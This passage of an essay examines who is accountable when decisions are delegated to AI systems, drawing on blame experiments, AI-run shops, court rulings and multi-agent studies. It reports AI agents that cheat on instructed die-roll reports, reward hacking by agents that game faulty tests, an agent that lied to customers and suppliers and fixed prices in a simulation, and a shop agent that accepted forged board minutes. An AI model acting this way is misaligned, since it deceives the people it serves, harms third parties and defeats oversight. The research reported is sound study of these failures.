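1. The first player could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for the first and second players and 1 point each for the other two.
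2. Instead of choosing, the first player could hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it.
3. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group. Bartling and Fischbacher treat the points taken as a measure of blame.

In another version, with different students, the first player could let a computerised die choose, and it picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. The table shows the average number of points players lost after an unfair split.

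| Who made the unfair choice | First player lost | Second player lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| First player (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

First players who delegated to a person lost 69 per cent fewer points than those who made the unfair choice themselves. Many of them seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent of first players delegated when somebody could take points away, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Delegating also earned the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, delegating still shifted blame in the same way and became more common.

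The people who imposed the penalties were not necessarily mistaken. Bartling and Fischbacher measure a player's responsibility by how much their move raised the probability of an unfair result. Of the 36 first players in the main version, 6 chose the unfair split and 20 delegated, and 8 of those 20 second players then chose unfairly. Before anyone moved, the probability of an unfair split was therefore 14 in 36, or 39 per cent. Delegating raised it only to 40 per cent, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100. By this measure, a first player who delegated bore about 2 per cent of the responsibility but received 25 per cent of the penalty.

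First players who delegated to a die lost more than those who delegated to a person, but about a third less than those who made the unfair choice themselves, and the total penalty fell by about a quarter. Delegating to a person moved the blame to that person, but a die cannot be responsible for anything, and some of the blame disappeared. An AI system falls somewhere between a person and a die, because it is not a person but can appear to have reasons for what it does.

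### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how delegating to a machine affects people's honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of experiments published in Nature. They paid 597 people for reported die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Nobody else saw the rolls. Ten honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three ways to instruct a machine to report them.

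| How people reported their rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose one of three datasets to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The likely explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing that they are cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie. Nobody could punish the participants, so fear of blame does not explain the difference.

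But executives often instruct people in the same vague way, as Wells Fargo's leaders did with their sales targets. Köbis and colleagues did not test the dial with human delegates, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the dishonesty came from using a machine and how much from setting a goal without saying how to reach it.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. Those who delegated cheated about as much as in the first experiment. After similar experiments with written instructions, 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves in future. These experiments provide little evidence that people delegate to machines in order to cheat, even though they cheat more once they use one.

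When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In a version about declaring income for tax, they wanted a machine to declare slightly less of it than a person (82.9 per cent versus 85.0 per cent).

The larger difference was in how often the instructions were followed. The researchers gave them to 975 people, whom they paid to comply, and to four large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. On the tax task, the models complied with such instructions about 60 per cent of the time. People complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the two tasks.

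Adding a warning reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such specific bans are an awkward remedy for a company, because somebody would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may well behave differently, but the newer models in the experiment were harder to correct than GPT-4, the oldest.

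These results bear on misconduct more than on bad judgment. A finance chief who wants false accounts normally needs accountants to go along, and some refuse or tell someone. At Regions, the warning about illegal fees came from the bank's own deputy general counsel. A company that replaces such people with software that follows instructions loses a check that works even if nobody punishes the person at the top. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Prosecutors often cannot prove intent, and a written instruction to falsify the accounts would make that much easier.

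### Whom observers blame

In 2017 Air Berlin went bankrupt, and fares on its rival Lufthansa rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The public remained angry, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". But the following year the office decided not to open a case.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), which opens with this episode, reports a laboratory experiment in which people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. If that is right, people with unpopular decisions to make have a reason to hand them to machines. This result is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, in which students punished people less for delegating to a person than for delegating to a die. Perhaps observers see an automated system as competent and a die as a way of dodging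 the choice, but nobody seems to have directly compared delegating to a person, a machine and a die.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, by contrast, found no support for some ethicists' worry that the public will excuse a judge who follows an algorithm's advice and punish one who departs from it. They ran two survey experiments about American judges, using three representative samples. A judge who takes advice still makes the decision, so the finding may not apply to a manager who lets the system decide.

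A company's own managers may also judge differently from the public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They attributed the documents to an AI tool for some managers, an AI employee called ALEX-3 for others, and a human employee called Alex for the rest. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents. Those in the AI tool group gave themselves 59 points on average, their team 21 and the AI system 14.

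Calling the AI system an employee made no significant difference on average. It did seem to matter to managers whose companies already listed AI agents, meaning software that can act on its own, on their organisation charts. This was true of 23 per cent of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey. In this group, managers who believed an AI employee had written the documents:

- gave themselves about 9 points less accountability and the AI system about 8 points more;
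- scored about 16 per cent lower at finding the errors;
- asked for an extra review 72 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

The group probably contained fewer than 200 people, spread over three conditions, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, reports the findings without mentioning that, in the draft, they appeared only in this group.

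Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the pattern to Fortune (2026) as "passing the buck". PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that one participant's colleagues said "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI system named Kevin. Emma Wiles says that a person owns every agent and will have to answer for what it does. Managers who feel less responsible and therefore check less carefully may have to answer for mistakes they didn't expect to be held responsible for.

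### Whom companies expect to blame

Companies do not agree on whom to hold responsible when AI fails. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Wharton study in which managers said this was unclear. *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software vendor ABBYY found a similar division among healthcare leaders. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), a round-up of such studies, lists the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board among the answers.

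Ordinary workers are even less sure who is to blame. In a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 20 per cent blamed the person using the AI agent, 18 per cent the IT team and 9 per cent whoever created the agent, Startups Magazine reports. Another 39 per cent said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know.

When surveyed, executives more often name someone who is accountable. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 514 chief information security officers by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Between 15 and 19 per cent said no single executive was accountable for AI governance, so more than four in five companies had presumably made one executive accountable. Companies with revenue below $1 billion most often chose the security chief (26 per cent), and those with revenue between $1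 billion and $10 billion most often chose the chief information officer (38 per cent). The largest companies most often chose a head of AI (22 per cent), though only 73 respondents worked at companies of that size.

The named executive may not control the system. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives worldwide, two-thirds of the chief information and chief technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*). In a survey by the communications software firm 8x8, 52 per cent of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for AI agents' errors even when somebody else controlled the agents (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*).

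Another IBM survey, reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, covered 3,221 executives at large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40 per cent of those organisations had changed their AI policy as a result. In Bovens's terms, the forum was often informed, but the survey does not show whether anyone had to justify a decision or faced consequences.

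The sponsors of these surveys sell software, advice or recruitment, and benefit when executives worry about AI. Technology chiefs also have an obvious reason to say they lack control. The surveys are useful mainly as evidence of confusion, and can't show whom companies have actually punished.

### Accountability sinks and moral crumple zones

Daniel Davies uses the term accountability sink for a procedure that removes a decision from any particular person's control, so that nobody can be blamed for it. In 1999 the airline KLM destroyed 440 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's airport because they had arrived without the right import papers. The employees had followed instructions, and the people who wrote them had not been thinking of live squirrels. An AI system that refuses loans or sets prices could also leave nobody to blame for its decisions.

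The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the opposite danger in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who happens to be near an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. In 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, and not the company. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was not blameless, but Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

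Davies's idea predicts too little blame for the people in charge, and Elish's predicts too much for the people below them. The experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether someone stands visibly between the system and the harm. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, a second player who made the choice took most of the blame, and total blame fell only when a die made the choice instead. Unlike the second player, however, a person in a moral crumple zone has very little choice.

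A sink is therefore most likely when the system acts without anyone's approval and many people each contributed a small part. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026), an essay without data of its own, describes a hiring system in which the data scientist, the software provider, the recruiter and the compliance officer can each explain their own step, but nobody can answer for the rejection. It distinguishes auditability, being able to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which needs a person who can justify the decision. The distinction is useful, but the essay probably goes too far in suggesting that better records make responsible people harder to find, because good records would show who set the system's goal and who ignored the complaints about it.

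A crumple zone is most likely when an employee has to approve the system's output or explain it to others. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems made. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, who would have signed the documents in a real company, had an average of four minutes for each one and missed many of the errors.

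Who gets blamed also depends on who is judging. A customer dealing with an automated system usually sees only the procedure, and so finds no one to blame. An employer or a prosecutor can search the records for a name, and the last person to touch the decision is the easiest to find. Both can happen in the same case, because blaming someone at the bottom takes attention away from the top. In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted subpostmasters, while the executives who had vouched for the computer system faced no charges.

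Technology chiefs' complaints of scapegoating are harder to judge. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that security chiefs could take the blame for AI incidents they cannot prevent. But senior people often have to answer for things they did not do. Carlos Abarca of TSB, for example, was fined for relying on a supplier's assurance when he had the power to check it.

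Naming a human owner for every AI system, as Yahnite and many management guides recommend, deals with the accountability sink but can create a moral crumple zone. According to SmarterArticles, 72 per cent of an expert panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers. One panellist called the phrase "autonomous decision-makers" a "governance fiction" that helps companies launder blame. A company can do the same by naming a junior employee who did not choose the system, cannot see how it works and has no authority to stop it. The owner needs enough time to check the system's decisions and the power to overrule it or switch it off, so the owner usually has to be fairly senior.

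## AI systems in management roles

No AI system is known to have run a large company. Systems with impressive titles decide very little, while those that do make decisions run small shops paid for by the firm that set them up. In every case so far, a person or company has had to answer for what the system did. Experiments on teams of AI agents provide some evidence about whether the agents respond to anything like accountability.

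### Titles without much power

In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese maker of online games, appointed a virtual person called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said that Tang Yu would speed up workflows, supply data for everyday decisions and help manage risk, which are roughly the functions of office software. The parent company's human directors stayed in place, and little public information has emerged since about which decisions, if any, Tang Yu makes without human involvement. Press reports emphasized a rise in NetDragon's share price over the following months, but the software probably had little to do with it.

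In 2024 IHC, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a seat on its board as an observer without a vote. According to Fergana News, a site that covers Central Asia, the 2025 version has a live news feed and tools for looking up financial figures and analysing the group's assets. The directors can ignore what it produces, and they remain accountable for their decisions.

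In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The member, called SKAI, analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members including SKAI, so SKAI has one vote in eight. The prime minister chairs the board.

SKAI's independence is doubtful. The fund does not count it among its four independent directors, and it runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn how. If so, those people may in effect have an extra vote.

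In principle, SKAI could lose its seat like any other director, because the fund reviews its board members every year and considers the results when deciding whether to end a term early. But there seems to be no public record of SKAI's votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has made a mistake. It was still on the board in September 2026, according to *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera article that appeared in Dominican Republic Post. Meanwhile, people have had to answer for the fund's results. The fund got a new head in December, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, and the president ordered a review of its leadership by 31 March 2027 (Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*).

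Albania's Diella has the grandest title, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but perhaps the least power. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens get documents from a government website. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that it was still a chatbot five months later. By August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama has since presented a new purchasing system in which Diella would supervise the technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. But people will still make the decisions, according to the government announcement *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*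 (Media and Information Agency).

The presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella, as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports. The actor Anila Bisha sued Rama, his cabinet, the state technology agency and a private company for €1 million over the use of her face and voice for Diella.

Prosecutors have separately accused senior officials at that agency, which built Diella, of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and by August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The case still weakens the argument that an AI minister is incorruptible, because someone could bribe the people who build it and choose its settings.

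### Shops that an AI system runs

As a test in 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Claudius would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

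Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an AI agent running a small shop, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For about a day, it claimed in its messages to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic bore the loss, and the people running the project could step in at any time.

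In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added machines in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal errors and manipulation remained a problem. When an employee complained about shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for an AI chief executive, Claudius accepted that staff had elected an employee, Mihir, as the actual chief executive, and the supervisors had to take back control.

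A similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal did much worse. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) mentions that reporters quickly manipulated it. They persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. A second AI system, acting as its chief executive, tried to stop the giveaways. A reporter then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers, and the system accepted them. Human executives can fall for forged documents too, but most would have telephoned a director first. An AI decision-maker can't usefully answer to a board if it can't identify the board's members.

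Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026, comes closest of any company to saying that an AI runs it. Its website advertises the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a slogan to "Luna, Owner". Luna is an AI agent that handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs' founders told ABC News that they mostly sit back and observe. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports, so it owes the rent whatever Luna decides.

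Luna, the AI agent running a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, ordered too many candles and set the employees' pay at $24 an hour for a man and $22 for two women. It explained in an email that the man had more experience, but did not explain why it offered no benefits. Within weeks of opening, the shop had lost $13,000, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an article for shopkeepers, puts the shop's revenue at only $2,000 around then. Many new shops lose money at first, so the loss is weaker evidence of poor management by Luna than the excess candles are. If one of the two women thought her pay was discriminatory, she would have to complain about Andon Labs, because the company pays her wages even though Luna set them.

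Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, though the kitchen had no stove, and later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers can see and called it the "Hall of Shame". This may be the only public sanction anyone has yet devised for an AI manager, and it is hard to see how it could affect Mona's future orders.

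AI models do much better in Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs designed. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 fee each day, orders stock by email and tries to finish a simulated year with as much money as possible. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026, and newer models may well have earned more. Models do better here than at Andon Market because a simulated vending machine has almost no fixed costs, whereas a shop on an expensive street has to pay rent and wages before it sells anything.

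Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated business, told a customer a refund was on its way and never sent it, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and fixed prices with competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and some of its messages suggest that it recognised that it was in a simulation. But a sales director with the same instructions would know that price-fixing can lead to prison. If a model fixed prices in a real market, prosecutors would have to look for a person who had intended it.

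### When a company blames its software

A company that puts an AI system in charge of something might try to disown the system's mistakes, as Air Canada did. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip, so it refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

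In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

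The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information rather than making a management decision. Still, later rulings mostly go the same way:

- Two weeks after Moffatt, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service liable for wrongly reporting that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The service had blamed its automated software, and the court replied in effect that it had chosen to use the software.
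- In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, sue the software company Workday over claims that its screening tools discriminated against him. Employers had delegated part of their hiring to the tools, so Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the claim. These were preliminary rulings and did not decide whether the tools discriminated.
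- In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about the funding of a campaign group, and treated the statement as xAI's own.

Companies can still win lawsuits over what their AI systems say. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. OpenAI won because it had warned users about errors, the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it, and Walters could not show any harm. The ruling did not rest on the idea that ChatGPT, rather than OpenAI, was responsible.

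The injured person can therefore usually find somebody to sue, which answers the simplest worry behind the accountability objection. But all these defendants were companies. The Canadian tribunal had no reason to ask who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot, and the airline's shareholders bore the cost, much as shareholders do when they sue over a human executive's conduct.

### Whether AI agents respond to anything like accountability

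Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, in which one agent hands out work and others check it. Such teams can be used to test whether agents behave better when another agent can question or reject what they do. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to set targets and stop Claudius from giving money away. Seymour Cash approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. A procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. In Bovens's terms, the procedure is control, while the chief executive resembled accountability.

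*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested such arrangements more systematically. In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to at most $1,000.

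Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, but the budget covered only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending, and the researchers measured how many cases the finished program caught. They compared one agent working alone with a team of a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part of the program. All the agents were Claude models, and each arrangement ran about 30 times per model.

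Teams usually chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
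|---|---|
| One programmer responsible for safety, plus a written safety specification | 31.8 points |
| One programmer responsible for safety | 26.4 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| A group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |

The programmer responsible for safety could change any file, including those written by others. Other changes did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work was the closest to accountability, because a reviewer could reject work and demand changes, but it did not close the gap even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible did not reliably help either, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

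To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or notice that it was missing patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The safety lead helped by making it somebody's job to look for such problems. This resembles the British Senior Managers Regime, except that nobody threatened the lead with fines or any other penalty.

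The result was weaker in other tasks. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, and neglected responsibility clearly explained the gap for only one of the five models. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team again helped, but another Claude model graded the proposals. In the sepsis task, "safer" also meant more expensive, so a hospital with a fixed budget might not agree that the lead made the better choice.

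In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied misconduct in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

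Working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then tried several ways to stop the copying, mostly in separate experiments:

| What agents saw as well as the cheat | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
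|---|---|---|
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |

The warnings in the table came before anyone had accepted the cheat. Once the record showed it as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled rejected, and when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

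News that a teammate had been caught and penalised reduced cheating, but about two-thirds of the agents still cheated. A human employee who had read the same note would probably have been more careful, though Vaid did not test people. The note is also a poor test of deterrence, because it combined a penalty with a reversal, and none of the experiments threatened the agent itself. Rejection may have had so little effect partly because the agents had no honest way to pass and the rejected code showed them how to cheat.

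The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A company choosing a model for this work would learn more from testing models on its own tasks than from any average.

Neither study shows how often these failures happen in companies. The tasks were short, and the researchers built an impossible demand into most of them, whereas a real manager can usually ask for a bigger budget or a corrected test. But companies sometimes set targets that nobody can meet honestly, as Wells Fargo did, so the experiments may be fairly realistic in that respect. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't run human teams on the same tasks, so their results can't show that people would have shared responsibility any better.

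Vaid's experiments also suggest that replacing an AI agent would remove most of a bad habit it had picked up, at almost no cost. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. But the replacement was the same model, and it still cheated about as often as an agent that had never seen anyone cheat.

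## Whether weak human accountability defeats the objection

Executives seldom bear a personal cost when an honest decision turns out badly. The parity argument uses this fact against the accountability objection:

1. Companies let human executives make management decisions, although these executives seldom pay personally for bad judgment.
2. Hardly anyone thinks that this disqualifies the executives.
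3. Therefore the lack of personal sanctions cannot, on its own, disqualify an AI system from making the same decisions.

An AI system may still be unfit to run a company because it decides badly, accepts forged documents or lies to customers, but those are problems with its conduct and don't depend on whether anyone can punish it.

The argument is stronger than a complaint about hypocrisy, because the law deliberately shields executives from liability. Judges protect honest decisions partly because personal liability would make directors too cautious. An AI system has no savings to protect, so it lacks this reason for caution. Its training could still make it too timid or too reckless, but a company can test for that. Anyone who accepts the courts' reason for protecting directors can hardly object that an AI system would also escape liability.

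Some writers on AI regulation compare people and machines by how well they perform. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that where a rule demands something vague, such as reasonable care, an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility, considers a pragmatic view on which responsibility is only about estimating and reducing future risk. On that view, the question is whether people or machines are riskier, and machines may be easier to assess because researchers can test them repeatedly. The paper also warns that this view might lead people to blame machines too leniently for past harm.

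The parity argument is much stronger for bad judgment than for misconduct. Managers whom American regulators accuse of falsifying accounts nearly always lose their jobs. But most management decisions are honest choices, and the objection is supposed to rule out AI for those too.

### Poor results do cost executives their jobs

Human executives face some accountability, even if it is weak. Roughly one in twenty American chief executives lose their jobs for poor performance each year, whereas an AI system has no job to lose in this sense.

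However, a board can remove an AI system more easily than a person, because it doesn't have to pay severance and no director loses a friend. Directors may still be reluctant to drop a system they chose, since that means admitting a mistake, but the same is true of chief executives.

The remaining part of this reply is deterrence. A chief executive can fear dismissal and may take more care as a result, whereas there is little reason to think an AI system would. But there is little evidence that this fear improves executives' decisions. If it does, the people who benefit should be able to see the improvement in the results, which a company can compare with an AI system's.

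A defender of the objection might say that a decision-maker needs at least some personal risk, so that 5 per cent a year is enough and zero is not. This is consistent, but it would also disqualify some people, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta and so cannot realistically be dismissed by its board. His fortune in Meta's shares gives him a strong reason to decide well, but that reason comes from owning them, not from having to answer to anyone. Few people conclude that founders like him must not make management decisions.

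### Strengthening human accountability instead

Another reply is that weak accountability is a fault to repair. A hospital that found nobody was checking its surgeons' work would start checking it rather than conclude that it could safely hire more unchecked surgeons. By the same reasoning, companies should make executives answer properly for their decisions before handing any decisions to machines.

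This is right, since the parity argument does not show that the present arrangement is good. But only a drastic reform would restore the objection. Making executives pay for bad judgment would mean abolishing the business judgment rule, and hardly anyone who quotes the IBM page is asking for that. The more realistic reforms, such as a moderate penalty that insurers are barred from covering, concern failed oversight rather than bad judgment.

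Those reforms also don't require a person to make each decision. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a regulator could fine a manager for relying on an AI system without checking it, just as one fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for relying on a supplier. Stronger human accountability is therefore a good reason to put conditions on AI decision-makers, but not to forbid them. It would defeat the parity argument only if executives were actually penalized for honest mistakes.

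### Explanation and blame

Sanctions are only part of accountability, which also requires someone to explain and justify what they did. Perhaps only a being who understands the harm and can care about it can do this properly. Philosophers have debated a closely related question, the responsibility gap, for more than twenty years.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for what the manual describes and the manufacturer answers for defects. This division does not work for machines that learn. In one example, lifts that adapt to a building's traffic leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which loses a lot of money. The lifts had no operator, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure because the system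 had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the problem to weapons that choose their own targets, and considers three candidates for the blame when one of them commits a war crime:

- The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk. Blaming them for a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
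- The commanding officer accepts the risk of a stray shell by firing artillery. But the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
- The machine cannot be a proper target of punishment unless it can suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for each death in war. A machine that could suffer in the required way would avoid this problem, but people would then owe it the same concern they owe a human soldier.

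The argument is somewhat weaker in business. Sparrow's premise is that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and a mistaken acquisition does not treat anyone that way. Closing a factory is an intermediate case. Nobody dies, but the workers may reasonably feel that somebody owes them an answer, much as Sparrow thinks somebody owes one to the relatives of the dead.

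Nguyen and colleagues think that machines cannot be made capable of remorse, but they accept that people can remove other obstacles to accountability. A company can divide up its employees' duties clearly so that they can't pass the blame around, and new laws could deal with some harder problems. Where accountability depends on remorse, governments can at most transfer accountability to people, for example by making them liable regardless of fault, or keep AI systems out of those decisions.

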